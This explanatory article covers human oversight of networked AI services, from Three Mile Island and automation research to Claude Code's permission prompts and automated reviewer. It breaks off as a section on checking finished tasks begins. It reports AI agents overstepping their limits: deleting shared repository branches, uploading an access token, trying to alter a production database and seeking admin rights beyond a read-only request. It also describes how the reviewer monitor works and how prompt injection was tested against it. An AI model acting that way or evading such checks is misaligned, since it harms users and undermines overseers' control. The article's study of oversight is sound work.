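# Interfaces for human oversight of networks of automated AI services

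## What a person needs in order to oversee automated services

Human oversight of an automated system means monitoring it, judging what it does, and being able to change or stop it in time. The subject is older than artificial intelligence, and engineers and psychologists first studied it in power stations, chemical plants and cockpits. It is relevant to AI because companies now connect AI systems to one another. An *AI service* does one bounded kind of task on request, such as drafting invoices, for a person or another system. An *agent* pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line. Services and agents that pass tasks and results to one another with little human action in between form a *service ecosystem*. Often one agent or program, the *orchestrator*, splits the task, assigns the parts and collects the results.

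An *overseer* may be a user, an operator or an employee of the developer. Overseers rarely observe the work directly. They learn about it through an *interface*, which includes screens, logs, summaries, alerts and requests for approval. They can change only what the interface's settings and stop controls affect. One small part of an interface can contribute to a serious accident, as happened at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979.

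### The valve light at Three Mile Island

The pumps that fed water to the steam generators of the second reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, stopped just after 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979. As designed, the plant's automatic systems shut down the turbine, opened a relief valve to lower the rising pressure, and dropped the control rods to halt nuclear fission. The relief valve should have closed thirteen seconds into the accident, when the pressure had fallen far enough, but it stuck open.

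A light on the control panel showed whether electric power was being sent to open the valve, but nothing on that part of the panel showed the valve's position. When the light indicated that the power had gone off, the operators concluded that the valve had shut. It was still open, and cooling water drained away for 2 hours and 22 minutes before anyone closed a backup valve. In the first 100 minutes, some 32,000 gallons escaped, over a third of what the cooling system held, partly through a second line that the operators were using to drain water.

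The operators had other evidence of the leak. Under one emergency procedure, a temperature of 200°F in the pipe below the relief valve indicated that the valve was open. The shift supervisor, William Zewe, remembered a reading of around 230°F, and the recorded data went up to 285°F. But a slight leak had kept that pipe hot for a long time, and Zewe attributed the reading to leftover heat. Meanwhile, about a hundred alarms had gone off within minutes. "I would have liked to have thrown away the alarm panel," the operator Craig Faust said later. A shift supervisor told the President's Commission that investigated the accident, led by John Kemeny, that the control room had never had fewer than 52 alarms lit. Industry bodies have since written alarm-rate standards to prevent this kind of overload. In a separate problem, two valves on the emergency water lines were closed, and a maintenance tag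 hung over one of the lights that would have revealed this.

The most damaging mistake was an intervention. Two minutes in, two large pumps started automatically and began pouring about 1,000 gallons a minute into the system. The operators saw the water level rising in the pressurizer, the tank that regulates the reactor's pressure. Trained to fear an overfull system, they shut one pump down and cut the other to less than a tenth of that flow. Steam soon formed in the reactor and pushed water up into the pressurizer, so the reading they trusted kept rising as the reactor emptied. If they had left the pumps on, the accident would have remained a minor inconvenience for the utility.

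The President's Commission found that inappropriate operator action was the major factor that turned the incident into a serious accident. It also found that poor training, unclear procedures and the design of the control room had contributed to that action, and it concluded that an accident of this kind was eventually inevitable.

Several research terms for oversight fit this case closely. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described *supervisory control*, in which a computer runs the process from moment to moment while a person sets its goals, watches, and occasionally steps in. A person is *in the loop* if the system must wait for their approval before it acts, and *on the loop* if it acts by itself while they watch and may intervene. The crew at Three Mile Island was on the loop, because the injection pumps started without anyone's approval and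 the crew could still turn them down. Writers on AI often use "in the loop" more loosely. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) includes feedback, validation and even data labelling.

*Situation awareness*, a concept that the engineer Mica Endsley developed in the 1980s, means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. The crew knew much of what was happening, because they saw the pressure fall and the level rise. But they misunderstood what this meant, so they prepared for the wrong danger.

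*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated system's output even when other evidence shows it to be wrong. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor (the EU institutions' data protection authority), describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with classifications suggested by an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, even among the experienced ones. *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, in The Straits Times, describes a trial at Volvo Cars in which almost 30% of people let a semi-autonomous car drive straight into an object on the road. As reported, that figure does not distinguish people who trusted the car from people who had stopped looking.

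### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating an industrial process can add to the problems with human operators instead of removing them. In her account, designers see operators as unreliable, so they automate as much as possible and leave operators the tasks they could not work out how to automate. These tasks tend to be an arbitrary collection, and nobody may have given much thought to supporting them. They mostly consist of watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

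Taking over from automation requires skill, and skill fades without use. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level with a few well-timed adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and makes the output swing around the target. After a long period of only monitoring, the experienced operator may perform like a beginner. Operators also lose their knowledge of the plant, because people readily recall only what they use often. They gain that knowledge by acting on the process and seeing what happens. In 1983, Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators and that the next generation would never have those skills.

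An operator also needs to know the current state of the process. Manual operators would sometimes arrive a quarter or half an hour before taking control to get a feel for it. Someone summoned by an alarm hasn't had this time to prepare. They are also taking over because something has gone wrong, when the process needs unusual actions and better than average skill.

Bainbridge used vigilance research from 1950 to argue that an operator cannot be relied on to just watch a system and call an expert when needed. The research found that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Automatic alarms therefore have to monitor the system, which raises the question of who will notice when an alarm is broken. Plant managers traditionally had operators fill in a log to keep them attentive, but a person can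 copy out figures without taking them in.

Bainbridge called the human monitor's task impossible. When a computer weighs more variables than a person can, and does so faster, the person cannot check in real time whether it is following its rules, and can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable. But the owners may have installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough for the job, and then it is hard to say whose decision should stand.

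Her remedies mostly cost money or efficiency:

- Automatic systems should fail obviously, since a controller that quietly compensates for a fault hides it until the fault is past controlling.
- If a person has to check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should make them by methods, and at a rate, that the person can follow, even where a faster method exists.
- Operators need regular practice, by hand or on a simulator.
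- All the information for one decision should be available without paging between displays.

She also warned that displays perfectly suited to normal operation can disguise the start of something abnormal. Her last irony is that the most successful systems may need the largest investment in training human operators, even though they rarely need one to intervene.

Bainbridge based her argument on control rooms and flight decks. She cited published studies for individual steps but ran no experiment of her own. Whether the argument applies to AI agents is partly an open question. Mitchell and colleagues argue that it does, but theirs is a position paper, and the evidence of skill loss among AI users is still early. They also identify differences that make the overseer's job harder. Unlike a gauge reading, a long text or a piece of code often has no single right answer to check it against. The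 overseer is often also the user, trying to get work done while approving the steps. An agent's report on its own work can also hide a failure, which is a worse fault than the valve light had.

### What more automation does to people's performance

Experimenters have since measured part of what Bainbridge described. The broadest summary is a 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues, which covers 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. Even Jamieson and Skraaning, who are sceptical of what such data can predict, call its criteria for selecting studies reasonable. The degree of automation rises when a machine does more of a given stage of the work or takes on a later stage. The stages are gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In a hospital, the degree would rise from a machine that flags a symptom to one that offers a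 diagnosis, then to one that recommends a treatment, and then to a pump that delivers it.

Because few of the original studies had published effect sizes, Onnasch and colleagues ranked the conditions within each study by degree of automation and by each result, then calculated how closely the two rankings matched. A correlation of +1 means the result rose with every step up in automation, −1 means it fell with every step, and 0 means there was no consistent relation.

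| What the experimenters measured | Studies | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as participants reported it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation was associated with better routine work and somewhat lower workload, but also with worse recovery and less situation awareness. The evidence for better routine work is by far the strongest. The workload result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and two of the twelve studies found a strong effect in the opposite direction. Five studies found a loss of situation awareness, four found no effect and two found a gain.

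The losses seemed to concentrate at the point where the machine stops analysing information for a person and starts choosing the action. In the six studies that went past this point, the correlation with routine performance rose to +0.68 and the correlation with recovery dropped to −0.90, though the recovery figure rests on only two of the six. This pattern fits the idea that people stay aware of a situation by making choices in it. Onnasch and colleagues recommended keeping people at least partly involved in choosing and carrying out actions where recovery from failure matters. They found no intermediate level of automation that brought the benefits without the losses.

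It is debatable how far these findings apply to a network of AI services. The participants were students in all but four of the experiments. The recovery measure also concerns complete breakdowns, after which people had to do the task by hand. A complete breakdown is noticeable, whereas a wrong answer from an AI service looks much like a right one. The awareness measure is more relevant because it included cases in which people followed incorrect advice or overlooked a problem that the automation had failed to flag. Jamieson and Skraaning object on more general grounds. They argue that complex technical systems differ in kind from simple ones and that their behaviour is essentially unpredictable. They therefore doubt that it is practical to use empirical data to deduce how well people will perform a task in such a system, and they prefer to build knowledge and extract design principles inductively.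 Their argument is a good reason to treat the 2014 figures as evidence of the direction of the effects rather than their size, and to look closely at actual products and incidents.

### Four conditions and three questions

Skill and attention are of little use to a person whose controls don't affect the system. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. On that basis, they argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if four conditions hold.

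*Causal power* is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A factory robot may need a stop button; for a tool that ranks university applicants, it may be enough that staff can disregard the ranking. A control that only seems to have influence, such as a stop button that malfunctions or a comment box whose contents everyone ignores, is a "pseudo-option" and does not count. *Epistemic access* means knowing enough, though not necessarily everything, about what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would lead to. *Self-control* means that the person can decide on an action and follow through, which exhaustion or boredom can prevent. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone supervising a fleet of self-driving vehicles, where so little happens that any normal person's mind would wander. *Fitting intentions* means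 that the person wants to reduce the risk, with due regard for everyone else's interests. A hiring manager who must both correct unfairness and pick the apparently strongest candidates may not wholeheartedly want to reduce the risk of unfairness.

All four come in degrees. How much of each is enough depends on the setting, and Sterz and colleagues don't set a threshold. Their definition therefore works better for finding out why an arrangement fails than for certifying that one succeeds. They apply it to Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

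On their account, the first three conditions also make a person morally responsible for an outcome, so someone who lacks the power or the knowledge to prevent a harm is not morally responsible for it, whatever their job title. They may still be blamed for it. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish, quoted in The Straits Times, calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash. Overseers seem to notice when they are in this position. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports a drone-oversight experiment in which participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to the drone's crash, than participants who had one.

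An interface designer has most influence over causal power and epistemic access. In Sterz and colleagues' list of features that help or hinder oversight, every technical feature, from stop buttons to explanations of outputs, supports one or both of these. Self-control and intentions depend on training, rest, motivation and how the employer has set up the job, though the interface can also affect them. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), a study based on design workshops, suggests that an interface that makes the work satisfying could improve an overseer's intentions. A dull interface can surely wear down attention.

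They lead to three questions about any interface for oversight. **What can the overseer see? Can they judge it? Can they act in time?**

The first two questions both concern epistemic access, but Three Mile Island shows why they should be kept separate. The panel did not show the position of the relief valve. The temperature of the pipe below it was available, but the crew could not tell what it meant. A designer who treats both problems as a lack of information will add more displays, which does not help in a room with a hundred alarms. The third question concerns causal power within a time limit. Sterz and colleagues observe that time pressure can remove power as well as knowledge, for instance when an overseer has only a split second to override an output. A failure on any one question is enough to defeat oversight, and an overseer who can act but cannot judge may do harm, as the crew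 did with the pumps.

### One wrong supplier record

An invented example shows how the questions apply to AI services. An eight-person firm repairs coffee machines for cafés. Its owner has set up an orchestrator that runs separate services for purchasing, invoicing and customer mail. She used to order the parts herself but has not done so for a year.

A supplier changes its catalogue, and a decimal point moves during the import. The firm's records now list a €140 valve at €14.

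1. The orchestrator passes a request for 20 valves to the purchasing service, which compares suppliers, finds this one by far the cheapest, and places the order.
2. The invoicing service takes the cost from the same record, adds the firm's usual 25%, and bills the cafés €17.50 a valve. The correct figure is €175.
3. The customer-mail service sends out the invoices. To two cafés that had asked about future repairs, it also confirms €17.50 as the current price.

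The firm owes its supplier €2,800 and has billed its customers €350, yet each service did its job correctly on the data it received, and testing any one of them alone would have found nothing wrong. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) describes the same pattern in a far more dangerous setting. Each output in a chain of steps becomes the next input, and parts that are valid separately can conflict once assembled. Delegation between agents also shortens the time between a failure and its consequences. The paper leaves aside how well operators can supervise such systems, but it insists that an operator's presence is no proof of oversight. Mitchell and colleagues point to another weakness of systems under an orchestrator, in which an agent fails to pass on information or to request it from the agent that holds it.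 This happens here too, when the supplier's order confirmation, which shows the true price, arrives in the general mailbox and the customer-mail service files it unread because it handles only letters from customers.

The owner's screen shows three green ticks and a one-line summary: 20 valves ordered, invoices issued, messages sent. The ticks mean that the services carried out their instructions. Like the light in the control room, they reflect the command but not its result. To see the error, she would need the unit price on the screen, along with the record it came from and the date of the last change.

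The overseer may see the price of €14 per valve and still be unable to judge whether it is right. A year ago she would have known at once that it was absurd, but now she may need to see last month's price or the supplier's confirmation beside it. If the summary presents the order as a 90% saving, automation bias will make her more likely to accept it. Requiring her approval does not solve this problem. If the purchasing service had stopped and asked her to approve an order of 20 valves for €280 from a supplier she knows, the low price would have looked like good news.

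Whether she can *act in time* depends on how far the error has spread. Before the order goes out, correcting one field in one record fixes everything. For some hours afterwards, the supplier may still accept a cancellation. The firm can replace a wrong invoice, though this means an awkward telephone call. It cannot take back an e-mail that a café has read, and the café may hold the firm to the price. A stop button on the orchestrator would prevent further mistakes but would not undo any of these. It would also leave the €14 in the supplier record, where the next order could use it.

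## Approving actions one at a time: permission prompts in Claude Code

The most direct way to let a person stop an agent's mistake before it takes effect is to make the agent ask before it acts. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, did this by default until August 2026. A developer describes a task in ordinary language, and the agent reads files, edits them and runs commands on the developer's computer. Under the old default, described in Anthropic's March 2026 product announcement *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the agent showed a *permission prompt* before every file change and every shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). It then waited for the user to allow or refuse that one action.

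A permission prompt shows the user an action before it happens, and the agent waits for as long as the user needs to decide. This protects the user only if they can and do judge the request. Some actions can do serious damage. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists incidents from the company's internal log in which agents deleted shared branches of a code repository after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and tried to alter a production database (one that a live service depends on).

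Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published in August, put the figure at 97%. Anthropic attributes such rates to *approval fatigue*, in which users give each request less attention as requests accumulate.

An approval rate can't establish this by itself. If 97 of every 100 requests are harmless, a perfectly attentive user also approves 97, and Anthropic grants that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. Users' efforts to avoid the prompts are better evidence that they found them a burden. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. Anthropic counts 5% who allow any shell command, and another 43% whose rules are broad enough to amount to nearly the same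 thing. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging people's files and finds that the user's review, or the lack of it, contributed to the damage in 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 cases, some of which are also among the 80, the prompt did not make clear what the command would do.

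### Why users question plans more than commands

Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it starts work. Users reject 39% of these plans but only 3% of single commands, which Anthropic takes as a sign that people scrutinise plans more. Part of the gap must have another cause, because users can turn down a plan without finding anything dangerous in it if they would rather do the job another way. Anthropic does not report how many of the rejected plans contained a mistake.

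Still, a plan is easier to judge than a single command, because it is in ordinary language and users know better than anyone what they wanted. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers who use coding agents why they step in while an agent is working. The most common reasons were that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction (65%), had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), or had changed more than they asked for (51%). Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. Users can spot the most common problems in a plan but rarely in a single command.

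Commands also come with less information. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on one line, while plans and previews of file changes are the most informative things agents show users. Even a short command can hide what it will do. In an example from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, a command to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it means approving everything inside the script. A single request also doesn't show where a series of actions is heading, which is the problem that *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) is named after. The owner of the coffee-machine firm would have faced this problem if she had approved the order for valves and then, separately, the invoices.

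Careful developers generally don't report making up for this by reading commands as closely as they read code. Wu and colleagues asked developers about seven types of action, from reading secret files to connecting to outside services, and 64% often approved at least one type without close review. The share was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the rest, a difference that could be due to chance.

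Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy incident involving agents, or of a worrying practice, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. Heavy users might hear of more incidents and also approve actions faster, but the difference remained when Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who inspected *diffs*, the line-by-line displays of what has changed in a file, were less likely to approve four of the seven types of action without close review, including destructive commands and access to secrets. The survey relied on self-reports and did not draw a representative sample, so it cannot show that inspecting diffs makes developers more careful, but the result fits the idea that people check more when they have something concrete to check.

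### One dangerous command among the routine ones

To measure whether people catch dangerous requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour was being studied. Partway through each session, the study replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the firm recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, even if the tester approved the prompt.

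Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) blocked the command. Anthropic tested its automated reviewer, an AI model that judges actions before they run, on the same commands, and it blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that the reviewer blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and that testers blocked 6 that the reviewer allowed. The other figures in the table are calculated from these by subtraction.

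| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Person blocked** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Person allowed** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the person or the reviewer could veto a command, together they would have blocked 137 + 800 + 6 = 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the reviewer alone. Adding a person would therefore have blocked six more commands out of more than a thousand, and would have required a prompt for every action.

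The testers also did worse on the commands that the reviewer missed, where a second check would have been most useful. They stopped 6 of the 116 commands that it let through (about 5%), compared with about 15% of those it blocked. If the testers' misses had been unrelated to the reviewer's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116. Whatever made these commands hard for the reviewer seems to have made them hard for people too.

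The figure of 943 was calculated, though, not measured in a test where people and the reviewer worked together. A tester who knew that a machine was also checking might have read even less carefully, as research on automation bias would predict, or more carefully if the machine had handled the routine requests first.

The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The reviewer's rate did not change with session length. The testers' decline is the clearest measurement of approval fatigue in an AI product so far, but Anthropic does not explain how the study decided when the dangerous command would appear. If the timing was not random, the people who reached their fiftieth prompt may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

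Fatigue explains less of the overall result than the headline suggests. The testers missed about 83% of dangerous commands even when they had seen few prompts. On these figures, a product that eliminated approval fatigue would still let most dangerous commands through.

### Habit and rarity

Two mechanisms could produce the decline within a session. One is habituation, in which people respond less and less to something that keeps happening without consequence. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said that their care had slipped as the months went on. They approved prompts they recognised without much thought, and when they were in a hurry they sometimes left out the review. Their repeated approvals may come from habit or haste, even when a product treats them as a sign of growing trust and offers to stop asking.

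Code review shows a similar drift over a longer period. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) follows people who repeatedly reviewed *pull requests* (proposed changes to a shared body of code) written by AI agents. From the first tenth of the reviewers' experience to the last, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the share of reviews that asked for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. The reviewers may have become less careful, but the agents' code may also have improved. The median response time rose from 3.9 hours early on to 13.5 hours later, which more careful reading or a growing backlog would explain equally well.

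The other mechanism is the rarity of real danger, which psychologists have studied for two decades in people who search images. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) varied how often the target was present. They had in mind airport screening and mammography, where almost every bag and breast scan is clear. People missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to a later paper, *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Psychologists call this the *prevalence effect*.

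This tendency to miss rare targets differs from the loss of vigilance that Bainbridge drew on in her argument about control rooms. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that the older vigilance experiments used signals that appeared briefly and vanished, so an observer could miss one by looking away. A mammogram stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on, and a permission prompt likewise stays until the user responds. People miss rare targets even when the evidence is in front of them and they can take as long as they want.

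The reason seems to lie in how they decide. *Signal detection theory*, the standard account of such decisions, separates two quantities. *Sensitivity* is how well a person can tell a target from everything else. The *criterion* is how much evidence they require before they report one. A person with good sensitivity and a very strict criterion will miss many targets they are able to recognise.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons, drawn from 29 publications, between a rare target and one present about half the time. When targets were rare, the criterion became stricter by 1.8 standard deviations on average (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14), while sensitivity did not reliably change. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which suggests that journals may have favoured striking results and that the true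 shift is smaller. The direction of the shift is hardly in doubt, and earlier studies found the same pattern in radiologists and airport screeners.

The same researchers describe a second threshold, which governs how long a person keeps looking before answering "nothing there". In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) instead attribute most misses to drifting attention, based on an experiment with 60 people. Both accounts can be true.

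If permission prompts work in the same way, a developer who has approved hundreds of harmless commands needs stronger and stronger evidence before refusing one. Feedback from the product may even strengthen this tendency. Caruso and colleagues found that the shift was larger by about one standard deviation when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. Claude Code users get roughly this feedback when they approve a command, it runs, and nothing bad happens. They would be most likely to miss very rare dangers. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a game in which players looked for illegal items. They found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

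The analogy is limited because a searcher looks for a known object, while a user reading a command has to work out what it would do. The testers did poorly early in their sessions, which suggests that this was difficult in itself, unless they brought habits from their daily work or assumed that nothing in a test environment could do harm. People also disagree about which everyday requests are risky. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), human reviewers who labelled 125 agent actions had an agreement score of 0.52, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

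Most attempts to reduce the prevalence effect have also failed. Wolfe's group later tried seven methods, including having people search in pairs and forcing them to respond more slowly. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only method that raised detection of rare targets was inserting bursts of trials in which targets were common and people got feedback, and it also produced more false alarms. Caruso and colleagues cite other work in which a forced delay did reduce the effect, so the evidence for adding deliberate friction to approval is mixed. The alternative is to change the mix of requests people see by having something else handle the harmless ones. Automatic review is meant to do this, and Anthropic's experiment was part of its case for the change.

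### How far the evidence goes

Anthropic sells Claude Code, commissioned the study and published the results in a post announcing a new default. It has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions. The same post reports that users in organisations who use automatic review ship about 25% more pull requests. The results may still be right, but nobody outside the company seems to have repeated the experiment.

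The 13.6% figure doesn't measure how many dangerous commands users stop in their own projects, because the testers had nothing of their own at stake. A developer whose own database is at risk might read more closely than someone paid to complete sessions in a test environment, but might read less when it's late in the day and they're behind schedule.

The experiment also measured only how many dangerous commands each side blocked, not how many harmless ones, so a reviewer that refused everything would have scored 1,053 out of 1,053. Anthropic's earlier tests fill part of this gap. On 10,000 actions from its employees' real work, the March 2026 version of the reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless ones. It missed 17%, or about nine, of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted, though with so few cases the true rate could be considerably higher or lower. Anthropic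 described the reviewer as a large improvement for someone who had been running the agent without any checks, but "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully read every request.

Evidence from real use agrees with the experiment but is weaker than it looks. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 and had a model grade each one on how severe any harm was, from 0 to 10, and how explicitly the user had requested the action. Level 7 meant harm such as deleting rows from a production database. Harm at that level or above occurred without an explicit request from the user in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions with automatic review.

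These percentages cover only sessions that Anthropic's safety system had already flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share their data. The rates for ordinary sessions are presumably far lower. Automatic review was optional at the time, so the people who chose it, and their tasks, may have differed from the rest. The grader was a model, and Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions there were or how the model's grades compared with human ones.

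The published results don't fully support Anthropic's claim that automatic review matched or beat manual review on every measure, because two of the tests had no human reviewers for comparison. In one, Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the automatic reviewer with synthetic cases. After Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, the share of these cases it missed fell from 12% to 7%. In the other, Trajectory Labs tested *prompt injection*, in which hostile instructions hidden in a web page or file are meant to take over the agent. Each of the Claude models running with automatic review faced 720 attempts, and none succeeded. But only 0.09% of attempts succeeded when Anthropic's latest models ran with no permission checks, so almost all of the protection came from the models themselves.

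The nearest independent comparison is more favourable to human approval. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of e-mail, travel and purchases. The assistant proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages.

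People who approved every action one at a time blocked 59.6% of the seven unwanted actions, over four times the rate of Anthropic's testers. Several differences could explain this. Each prompt described the action in plain language, including the amount, recipient or data involved. There were only 18 prompts, and the prevalence effect suggests that having seven unwanted actions among them should have kept people alert. The two rates also do not measure quite the same thing, because the seven actions were mostly unwelcome rather than dangerous.

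Yan's second group used a kind of automatic review. A model cleared 8 of the 18 actions and referred the other 10 to the person, including all seven that went too far. People blocked only 53.9% of those seven, slightly less than the group that saw every action.

Rules that users set themselves did worst. A third group chose a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private information. This group blocked about 40% of the unwanted actions. For 114 of their 140 rules they chose "ask", which put off the decision until the prompt appeared, and most of the unwanted actions that went ahead did so because participants approved them at that point. Participants in all three groups reported a high degree of control, and their ratings did not reflect the difference in protection. Yan's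 study was also a simulation, with one small sample, and not all of the third group came from the original random assignment. But it suggests that even a well-chosen prompt in plain language does not make people refuse.

### What automatic review leaves to the person

Anthropic introduced automatic review, called *auto mode*, as an option in March 2026 and made it the default for new sessions on its individual and small-team plans from 14 August. A separate model checks most actions before they run. Actions that only read information run without this check, as do edits inside the project folder, which the developer can inspect and reverse later. The model compares what an action would actually do with what the user asked for, and looks for actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. A quick check clears most of the actions it reviews and flags the rest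 for a slower check.

In one of Anthropic's examples, an engineer asked for read-only access to billing data, and the agent tried to assign a role with full administrative control over the account. The reviewer blocked the action because it did not match the request. A person reading the raw command might not recognise the role or notice the mismatch. The reviewer also runs when an agent hands part of its task to another agent, and again when the result comes back. This matters in a service ecosystem because the second agent receives its instructions from the first, and they look to it like instructions from the user.

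In auto mode, users set limits in advance instead of answering each request. They specify which systems count as their own, which kinds of action the reviewer should always block, and which exceptions it should make. Some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service, are blocked by default, and a user who wants one must leave auto mode or run the command by hand. The broad standing rules that many users had written to silence the prompts don't apply in auto mode.

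When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the job, or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking for manual approval. Such *escalation*, in which a rule requires a system to hand a decision to a person, should produce far fewer false alarms than the old prompts did. At the March rate of 0.4%, it would take about 5,000 harmless actions in a session to produce twenty mistaken blocks. A request that reaches the user after repeated blocks therefore probably means that something is wrong, either with what the agent is attempting or with the limits the user has set.

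The evidence about rare targets suggests that this is a better way to use a person's attention, but it is less certain that people will judge the escalated actions well. Yan's participants approved nearly half of the problems that a model had flagged for them. A developer who hasn't read a command for weeks may also be worse at judging one, the same loss of skill that Bainbridge described in plant operators. The rule counts only the actions that the reviewer blocks, so a dangerous command that the reviewer wrongly allows causes no escalation. The user will learn of it only by watching the work or seeing the damage. Anthropic still advises people to review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production systems.

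Auto mode moves the user from approving each action to monitoring the agent, so oversight depends heavily on whether the user watches. Many users had already stopped approving actions one at a time before the default changed. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) analyses millions of interactions with the company's models. Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

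Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. A *turn* is the work an agent does before it finishes, asks something or is interrupted. People with around 10 sessions interrupted about 5% of turns, and more experienced users about 9%. Anthropic concludes that as people gain experience, they shift from checking each step beforehand to letting the agent work and stepping in when it goes wrong. It therefore argues that rules requiring a person to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

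Experienced users' more frequent interruptions may not mean closer oversight. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* notes that even these users leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted. People who don't approve actions before they run have more occasion to interrupt, and Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction. The most common reasons for interrupting, as classified by Claude, had little to do with danger. They were to supply missing context or corrections (32%) and to stop an agent that was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). These interruptions are signs that people are steering the work, but they don't show that the same people would notice a harmful command.

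Wu and colleagues found no sign that developers who give their agents more freedom compensate for it elsewhere. Those who reported granting more autonomy also approved more actions without close review, and they were no more likely to use safeguards such as restricted access. In the same survey, 57% said that they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. How much they can watch depends on how long the agent works. Half of all turns in Claude Code lasted less than about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

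On the most complex tasks, Claude Code paused to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic regards these pauses as a useful form of oversight, but cautions that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments.

On 22 October 2026 Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its other Claude apps from the following week, for new sessions on the same kinds of plan. Anthropic's published comparison with manual review covers only Claude Code. Programming is unusually well suited to checking an agent's work afterwards, because developers can test code before they release it and usually restore an earlier version if it fails. Users of the other apps may be more like Yan's participants and the owner of the coffee-machine firm, whose agent sends messages that nobody can take back.

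## Checking a finished task: the Magentic-UI experiments

People who let an agent work without approving each step have to judge its result afterwards. A programmer can run tests, but someone who asked for a price comparison relies mostly on the *trace*, the interface's record of the agent's plan, steps, reasons and results. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of whether people can find an agent's mistakes using the trace.

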